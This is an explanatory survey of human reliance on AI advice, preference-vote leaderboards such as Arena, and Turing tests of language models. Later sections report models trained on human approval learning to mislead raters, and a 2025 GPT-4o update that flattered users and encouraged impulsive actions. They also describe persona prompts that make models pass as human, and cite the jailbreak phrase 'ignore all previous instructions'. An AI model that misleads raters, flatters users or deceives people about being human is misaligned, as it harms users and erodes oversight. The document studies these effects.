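This finding also makes reliance harder to measure, because the judge-advisor design itself makes people answer before they see any advice. In an office, the recommendation may already be on the screen when someone opens the file. Experiments that collect a first answer may therefore underestimate how often people accept wrong advice in ordinary work. But without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone whose answer matches the advice got it from the advice.

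### Following too often, or on the wrong occasions

Counting mistakes can lead to contradictory conclusions about how much someone should rely on an AI. Suppose someone accepts 20 of the 24 right recommendations and 12 of the 14 wrong ones in the 100 cases above. They get 56 + 20 + 2 = 78 right. The AI alone gets 80, so it seems they should have followed it more. But 12 of their 16 avoidable mistakes came from following wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

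Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses the occasions. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. The method uses four scores:

- The baseline is what the better of the two would achieve alone. In the example it is 80.
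- The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve by choosing between the two answers case by case. If the clues always reveal which answer is right, it is 94.
- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- The actual score is what the real person achieves.

Two losses follow:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

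discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the performance the partnership loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is what it loses by following the AI in the wrong cases. Both are expressed as fractions of the most the partnership could gain over the better partner alone, which is 14 cases in the example.

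| Right and wrong advice followed | Actual score | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 24 and 0 of 14 | 70 | 70 | 1.71 | 0 |
| 24 of 24 and 14 of 14 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 of 24 and 12 of 14 | 78 | 86 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 18 of 24 and 7 of 14 | 81 | 93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

The person in the last row follows the AI in 25 of the 38 disagreements. The ideal number is 24, so telling this person to change how much they trust the AI would achieve almost nothing. They need help recognising its mistakes. The person who scored 78 follows it 32 times, which is too often, and also chooses badly when to follow it.

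When Guo and colleagues applied their method to the LSAT questions in Bansal's experiment, they found that participants followed the AI more often than ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. An interface that only lowered their general trust in the AI would therefore have helped them little.

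They found a different problem in Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from using their answers alongside the AI's. An experiment like that has almost no chance of showing complementary performance, whatever the interface.

The third reanalysis covers a 2021 experiment on forced thinking by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some had to make a prediction before they saw the AI's, and others saw it from the start. The two groups were about equally accurate. According to Guo and colleagues, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without making people better at spotting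 the AI's mistakes.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much an ideal decision-maker could have known. Some of an AI's errors leave no clue, so people can't be blamed for missing them. The main benchmark estimate in the three reanalyses treats every error as detectable, which makes people look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues also calculated a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions held with that estimate too.

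### People with AI against the better of the two

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, as Mishra and colleagues report, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better alone and to improve it when the person was. The combinations also did worse on decisions than on tasks that involved creating something.

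This is a demanding comparison. The person in the example fails it because their score of 78 is 2 below the AI's, even though using the AI raised their score from 70. A hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge may care more about the 8 additional cases the doctor gets right with the AI than about the 2 by which the doctor still trails it.

The comparison also becomes harder to pass as AI improves. Suppose a newer system gets 95 of the 100 questions right and the person still gets 70. Both are right on 68, only the AI on 27, only the person on 2, and neither on 3, so together they can get at most 97. If the person corrects the AI on those 2 questions but wrongly rejects its answer on 3 of the 27, they get 94 together, which is worse than the AI alone. Such a loss does not mean that people have become worse at using advice.

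Later work has also questioned whether gains in accuracy are evidence of better decisions. Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues, whose analysis Mishra and colleagues build on, pointed out that when an AI is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their accuracy. In the first example, a person who accepts half of the contrary advice at random gets 75 right on average. If a more impressive logo persuades them to accept 80% of it, still at random, they get 78. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the logo had improved the person's decisions.

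### Three ways to count over-reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments from 2018 to 2025 that measured it through behaviour, and sorted them into three groups. Ten take the traditional view, which compares the person's final answer with the advice and ignores their first answer. Another ten use the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two take what Federico Cabitza and colleagues call the dominance view, which is based on whether the advice improved or worsened the outcome.

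The choice of definition makes a large difference. The table applies three definitions to the person who scored 81 in the example. The third is a pair of formulas that divide by all the disagreements, taken from the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review.

| Definition | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional view: share of all wrong advice followed, and of all right advice not followed | 13 of 20 (65%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
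| Schemmer and colleagues: the same, but only where the first answer differed from the advice | 7 of 14 (50%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Appendix formulas: share of all disagreements | 7 of 38 (18%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |

The person behaves the same way in every row. The traditional view makes over-reliance look like by far the main problem, partly because it counts the 6 cases in which the person had independently made the same mistake. The appendix formulas make the two problems about equal. The dominance view shows that the advice improved 18 answers and spoiled 7. The "over-reliance rates" in two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same denominator.

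Most of the 22 studies also asked participants for opinions, such as how much they trusted the AI or how confident they felt. Raees and Papangelis conclude that whether people rely on an AI appropriately cannot be judged from such ratings. In the hotel-review experiment, for example, trust ratings were nearly identical with and without highlighted words, although participants followed correct advice 9 percentage points more often with the highlighting.

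Ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. The ratings therefore explain about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even a perfect correlation would only help predict how often people follow advice, not whether they should, since someone who trusts an AI completely and follows all of its advice also accepts all of its mistakes.

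Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly people recruited online for small payments. Professionals may behave differently. Logg and colleagues found that people who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than members of the public did, and were less accurate as a result. A hospital or bank that based its safeguards on the studies of novices might therefore guard against over-reliance when its staff relied on AI too little. In seven of the studies, the researchers simulated the AI by writing its advice in advance.

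Seven of the studies reported that a change to the system or the task improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance worse, and six reported no clear effect. Nearly all the studies used questions with a known answer and advice that people could accept or reject. These measures are hard to apply to open conversation with a language model, where a user may take one sentence of a reply, ignore the rest and ask again.

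### Used cars and agreeing verdicts, 2026

Mishra and colleagues found in a 2026 experiment that a more informative display can make people follow an AI more without helping them notice its errors. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts supplied the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model was right on 75% of them.

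The researchers randomly assigned participants to four displays. The first showed only the model's overall verdict. The second added two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs and one based on the specifications. The third showed the overall verdict with a written explanation, and the fourth showed all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

| | Overall verdict only | Partial verdicts added | Explanation added | Both added |
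|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions correct | 61.8% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% | 64.6% |

With fuller displays, participants made more accurate decisions but also followed a larger share of the AI's wrong advice. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) rose only from about 0.31 with the simplest display to 0.38 with the fullest, so almost all the extra accuracy came from following the AI more often. All four groups scored below the AI's 75% accuracy and would have done better by following it every time. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was right.

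When the partial verdicts agreed, people who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0% against 70.8% without the partial verdicts) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). Showing partial verdicts that disagreed left people's decisions almost unchanged. Mishra and colleagues had expected the partial verdicts to help most in that case, because a conflict might warn people to look more closely.

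Agreement between the partial verdicts was no sign of accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. The participants did not know this and never learned which of their answers were correct. Outside the laboratory, two assessments that agree are often more reliable than two that conflict, so the participants had some reason to find agreement reassuring. But it was weaker evidence than it looked, since both partial verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

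The researchers did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the model's. "Followed" in the table therefore means only that the participant's decision matched the model's, and some participants would have made the same decision without it. This matters less for comparing the four displays, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. But the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues can't be calculated without a first answer, so the 64.6% here can't be compared with the 31% of wrong advice that people adopted in the hotel-review experiment.

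## Ranking models by human preference votes, 2023 to 2026

The experiments on advice mostly used questions with known answers, but many requests to chatbots, such as for a poem or a holiday plan, have no single correct answer. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley and other Californian universities opened Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the answer they prefer out of two and models are ranked by the votes. It was later renamed LMArena and then Arena.

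### Two unnamed answers

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena collects votes. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models or choosing "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names, and Arena ignores any votes cast after that. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons because they could not expect so many different people to apply the same marking scheme.

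By January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes were about a single reply.

The case for votes rests largely on the weaknesses of benchmarks. A benchmark needs an answer key, and its fixed set of questions can leak into a model's training data. Arena's visitors ask their own questions, which developers cannot see in advance. Chiang and colleagues grouped the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest with only about 1% of the prompts.

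The mix of prompts affects the ranking. GPT-4 beat the weaker Llama 2 70B 97% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python, but only 53% of the time on requests for film recommendations. Another language model judged these comparisons. If more programmers visited the site, GPT-4's lead would grow even though neither model had changed. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts may differ from those of people using a model at work.

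### From votes to scores

Arena ranks AI models using the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams. It accounts for the strength of each opponent, whereas ranking by share of votes won would favour AI models that happened to meet weak opponents.

Suppose each model i has a strength sᵢ and beats model j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). A model twice as strong as its opponent then wins two votes in three. The site's scores put strength on a logarithmic scale, where 400 points stand for a tenfold difference, so sᵢ = 10^(Rᵢ/400). Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by sᵢ gives

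P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64. The leading model should win about 64% of votes.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

With only two models, the lead can be calculated directly as 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses). A model that wins 640 votes and loses 360 leads by 100 points. With hundreds of models, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

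This also lets the site compare models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that strength is a single quantity, which may not hold if A is better at code and C at poetry. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 1,500 means nothing without other scores to compare it with.

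### How careful are the voters?

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge a sample of users' votes comparing GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters on 73% to 83% of the pairs, and with each other on 79% of the pairs for one weaker model and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

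Much of that agreement would have occurred anyway, because GPT-4 Turbo usually won whoever was judging. Against Llama 2 13B, it won 81.2% of the original votes and 89.4% of the first student's. Two people who favoured it at those rates without reading the answers would agree about 75% of the time, slightly more than the 72.8% that Chiang and colleagues observed. With ties ignored, the κ statistic, which PARADISE used to correct for chance agreement, ranges from roughly −0.1 to 0.4 across the four comparisons of voters with students. A single vote is therefore weak evidence about which answer is better, although the voters and the students preferred the same model overall.

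Careless voting also brings scores closer together, because votes cast at random pull every model's win rate towards 50%. A fall in win rate from 89.4% to 81.2%, for example, reduces a model's lead from about 370 points to about 250. Random votes don't change the order of the models, but a preference that most voters share, such as for longer answers, can change it, and collecting more votes will not remove that effect.

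### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, asked why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) tests whether the answers' writing style could explain these rankings.

The method adds style to the Bradley-Terry calculation. For each vote, the logarithm of the odds that the left-hand answer wins is

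(strength of left model − strength of right model) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here z₁ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The other three terms compare the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages in the same way. The calculation estimates the strengths and the γs together, and can separate them because a model's answers are longer in some comparisons than in others. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the calculation attributes the extra wins to length.

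The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the share of votes that an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature would win against an answer from an equally strong model. This assumes that LMSYS scaled the feature differences by their standard deviations, as is usual.

| Feature | Coefficient | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% |
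| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% |

The advantage from length is about 43 rating points, more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so answers with lists seem to have won mostly because they were long.

With all four features included, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed the same.

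There is less evidence on tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounds to the ranking calculation, and concludes that sentiment does affect votes. The blogger ascl1u tried to predict the winners of 140,000 comparisons from 11 features of the text alone. The predictions scored 0.656 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Word count mattered most, and a score for sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with the user, had no detectable effect. That could mean sycophancy rarely wins votes or that a simple score misses most of it.

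The site's critics have mostly relied on examples to argue that voters reward confident answers. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the voter preferred an answer stating that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI blamed the vote on the answer's confident appearance. But the voter may have liked something else about it, and Surge AI has a commercial reason to find fault with unpaid voters.

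LMSYS acknowledged that its correction can go too far. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better, so the calculation may attribute to length what voters liked about the content. The correction can also miss much of what misleads voters. If two answers have the same length and format but one contains a convincing mistake, none of the four terms adjusts for voters who fail to notice it. LMSYS therefore hoped to run randomised trials, which could, for instance, show some voters an answer and others a shortened version with the same content.

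Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard, launched in 2025, that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting, since users may prefer whichever answer arrives first.

### The best of 27

A company can also improve its ranking by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March that year. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

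Every score includes some luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is true, but the complaint was that a company can benefit from this noise if it is allowed to discard the lower score.

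The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena replied that the gain depended on the spread between variants, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

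These estimates appear to measure different things. Suppose 50 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 6 points, which is realistic for 3,000 votes. The best score will be about 13 points too high on average, close to LMArena's figure. Now suppose that 20 variants differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The best score will be about 48 points above the variants' average, and about 45 of those points will remain however many new votes are collected, because voters prefer that variant.

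LMArena sees the second kind of gain as part of the leaderboard's purpose, which is to help companies find their best model. But a company that chooses among variants by their votes selects for anything that wins votes, including length and tone. Meta's entry for Llama 4 was an extreme case. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site then added the publicly released version separately.

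Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for. The policy (LMSYS, 2024) did let companies test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies could test several variants at once, so a smaller developer reading the old rules might not have realised this was allowed.

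Companies whose models appear more often also collect more prompts and votes to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters.

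### When developers train on approval

Developers also use people's ratings to train models, by making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If convincing mistakes can fool raters, this training may make models' mistakes more convincing. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether answers were correct, using answers a model produced before and after it was trained on human feedback. The training made the answers more persuasive but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming tasks.

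OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Later trials measured how sycophantic answers affect people over time.

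The update made several changes, including adding a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. Because it changed several things at once, the company could not say how much the button ratings had contributed.

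OpenAI released the update after its automatic tests looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response.

Users probably did like the model, as the trial found. But OpenAI mistakenly treated their approval as a sign that the model was behaving well, which is a failure of construct validity.

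### Voters became harder to please

A thumbs-down judges one answer on its own, whereas most Arena votes compare two. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that this difference matters when developers compare ratings collected in different years. The study used 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, and included only models that had not changed in that time, such as dated versions that developers promise not to alter.

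People became less willing to accept either answer, even when the models stayed the same. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. However, people went on preferring the same models, and the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend during 2024.

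Chen and colleagues also found the rise among voters they could follow for at least a month, which suggests that it did not come only from new visitors with higher standards. They identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may sometimes be several people. The rise persisted after they allowed for the language, type and difficulty of the prompts. However, the data did not include the prompts themselves, so the questions may have become harder in ways that the difficulty labels did not capture.

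Models improved enough to offset voters' higher standards. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so a developer who looked only at those votes would have missed the improvement.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

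Arena's main ranking, for everyday text conversations, covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes by 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the site's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June, from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Some of the companies whose models it ranks are therefore also its customers.

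The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still let companies test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. If those votes came before the model's release, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with lucky scores, but it does not meet Singh and colleagues' first demand, that the site publish the results of every variant tested.

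The leading models have similar scores. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the rankings each week, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in mid-November with 1,527 ± 10 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1,501. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first would beat the tenth in about 54% of votes. Chiang and colleagues proposed ranking one model below another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap, and under that rule at least the top three would share first place. A week later, IT之家 reported the same top two models with unchanged scores.

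Arena also ranks models separately for other kinds of work, and the order can be quite different. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh for text, 24 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, but first for building web pages, where it led Gemini 4 Carbon by 55 points. (The rankings list Fable 5.2 at different effort settings.) It was also first in the agent ranking, which uses percentage measures such as how often a model completes a task.

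Fable 5.2 scored 1,503 points for text, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company. The equal scores could mean that the two answer everyday prompts about equally well, or that the newer model's answers are better in ways that voters do not notice or do not value.

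## Turing tests of large language models, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have run Turing tests of large language models with far more judges than the contests of 1991 and 2014 had, and some have added random assignment and a control program. In a Turing test, the better answer can lose because it seems too good to have come from a person, whereas Arena's voters know that machines wrote both answers and choose the better one.

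### One hidden partner

The largest of these tests was an online game from the company AI21 Labs. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that over 1.5 million people played it in its first month. A player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot, in messages of up to 100 characters, and then guessed which it was. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. Each had a persona prompt, an instruction to speak as a particular kind of person. One bot played a witty production worker from Rio de Janeiro who made spelling mistakes and was bad at maths. Some bots left the chat if a player was offensive.

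Players guessed correctly in 60% of games with a bot and 73% of games with a person, or 68% of games overall. The partner must therefore have been a bot in about two games out of five, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right about 60% of the time. In signal detection terms, the players had a d′ of about 0.9 and a slight bias towards answering "human".

Some players pretended to be bots, which made the others look worse at recognising people than they were. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes a test that discourages this by paying both the questioner and the hidden human a bonus if the questioner correctly identifies the human.

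In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones, Rathi and colleagues ran a smaller but better controlled test. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to five groups. People in four of the groups were interrogators, who each questioned one hidden witness for up to five minutes. The witness was GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, ELIZA (Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s) or a person from the fifth group.

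Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. In a replication with students, the figures were 77% for GPT-4o and 71% for real people.

Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. If they had only been guessing, the two rates would have been the same. The gap gives a d′ of about 0.34, with a bias towards answering "human". Interrogators who met GPT-4 were wrong about it more often than right, as the paper's title suggests, but as a group they could tell it from a person slightly better than chance.

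### Two hidden partners

In Turing's three-party game, the interrogator questions a human and a machine at the same time. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported 1,023 five-minute games of this kind in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their May 2026 version in the journal PNAS, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, adds fifteen-minute games.

The three-party test is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it with a real person instead of an idea of how people talk, and an interrogator's general readiness to answer "human" no longer helps it. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which interrogators pick it as the human, so it will be 50% if they can't tell the two apart. Jones and Bergen note that in earlier three-party tests of older language models, interrogators caught the machine more than 90% of the time.

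Signal detection theory predicts how much the second witness should help. In the GPT-4 study, interrogators distinguished ELIZA from humans with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2, which corresponds to picking the human about 80% of the time when the two are side by side. In Jones and Bergen's three-party games, interrogators picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time in five-minute games and 83% of the time in fifteen-minute games.

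### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and, separately, 158 people through Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and could send one message at a time to each witness. The interrogator then chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence in that choice and gave a reason. A typical round lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

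Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included recent news and background that the human witnesses would share, such as the course timetable for the student games. The persona prompt added a character, a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this prompt, along with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, after trying five prompts and seven models. They then ran new games, so lucky scores in the trial did not inflate the results, but the results still reflect a carefully chosen prompt.

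| Machine witness | Wins among students | Wins among online participants | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 23% |
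| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 21% |

ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators. If they had also judged it human in half of its games, the most likely explanation would have been that they were not paying attention.

### Can 45% count as a pass?

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. LLaMa with the persona prompt passed among the students by winning 49 of 108 games, or 45%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so it includes 50%, but it also includes 37%, a rate at which students would have picked the human in 63% of games. There were therefore too few games to establish whether students could tell LLaMa from a person.

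(The paper gives a p-value of 0.08 for this test. Its z-score of −0.961 actually corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.17, which leads to the same verdict.)

A rule like this makes passing easier when there is less data. If LLaMa had won 490 of 1,080 games, its win rate would still have been 45%, but it would have failed because that rate would have been significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt passed under the same rule among online participants, although it won only 42% of its 76 games.

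The ELIZA check rules out the possibility that every interrogator was guessing, but a sample large enough to show that people can spot ELIZA may be too small to reveal a much smaller difference.

Careless interrogators pull a win rate towards 50%, so carelessness can't explain GPT-4.5's win rate of 73%, which was significantly above 50% in both groups. But the result also means that GPT-4.5 was not, strictly speaking, indistinguishable from people. Interrogators were responding to a real difference, and if they had reversed all their verdicts, they would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that two people might also differ in this way, because some people come across as more human than others.

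With the same persona, LLaMa won 45% of games among students and 65% among online participants, a gap too large to put down to chance. The model was the same and the prompts differed only in background information, so the people probably account for most of the gap. The students may have been better interrogators, or student witnesses may have been easier for fellow students to recognise as human, because they shared knowledge such as the latest slang and where to get lunch on campus. Pairing student interrogators with online witnesses, and the reverse, would distinguish between these explanations, but Jones and Bergen ran the two groups separately.

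### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen ran a third study with fifteen-minute games because five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses. It had 205 online participants and 396 games, with a median of 44 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the study used GPT-5 with the same persona.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA 16 of 95 (17%). GPT-5's rate was only just significantly above 50%. LLaMa's 95% interval runs from about 48% to 64%, so any advantage interrogators had over guessing was very small. That makes this pass more convincing than the one among students.

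It is less clear whether the extra time helped interrogators. GPT-5's win rate of 59% is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved with online participants, but the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa did not change, and its win rate among online participants fell from 65% to 56%, though this fall could be due to chance. Interrogators in the five-minute study were also more accurate against LLaMa in longer games.

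### What interrogators asked

Turing imagined interrogators asking about poetry, arithmetic and chess. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61% of games and explored opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions (for example, "ignore all previous instructions"). Questions about the weather or about human experiences worked worst. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love, which helps them answer such questions.

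Interrogators chose their own questions, so these comparisons do not show that the questions themselves made the difference. Someone who thinks of trying a jailbreak may be better at the task anyway. However, neither how much people said they knew about language models nor how often they used chatbots consistently predicted their accuracy.

Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by the witness's language (27% of reasons), such as a typo, or by how the conversation flowed (23%). Verdicts were more accurate when interrogators based them on how a witness handled questions or on something the witness did not know. One interrogator chose a witness as the human because it lacked knowledge that any AI should have, though fifty years earlier such ignorance would have suggested a machine.

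Typos were a poor guide in *Human or Not?* as well. In 26,000 chats with a comment about spelling, players identified the bots only 54.7% of the time. Jannai and colleagues suspect that players assumed only a person would make spelling mistakes, although the prompts told some bots to misspell words. Questions about religion, personal opinions or relationships made almost no difference, but players who discussed geopolitical conflicts identified the bots 68% of the time.

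### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that Finnish judges would catch the model more often than Americans had, because models have less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Passing as a member of the Finnish majority had also been hard in earlier imitation games, even for Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country.

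Thirty-six people completed the test in May 2026. Each sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, saw both answers at once, and had to ask at least three questions before a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen final verdicts were correct and 16 were wrong. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the judges said they were unsure.

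The prediction failed, but the sample is too small to show that the judges had no ability at all. The 95% interval for their accuracy on the 33 decided verdicts runs from about 35% to 68%. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was so it could match the length, which may have helped it pass.

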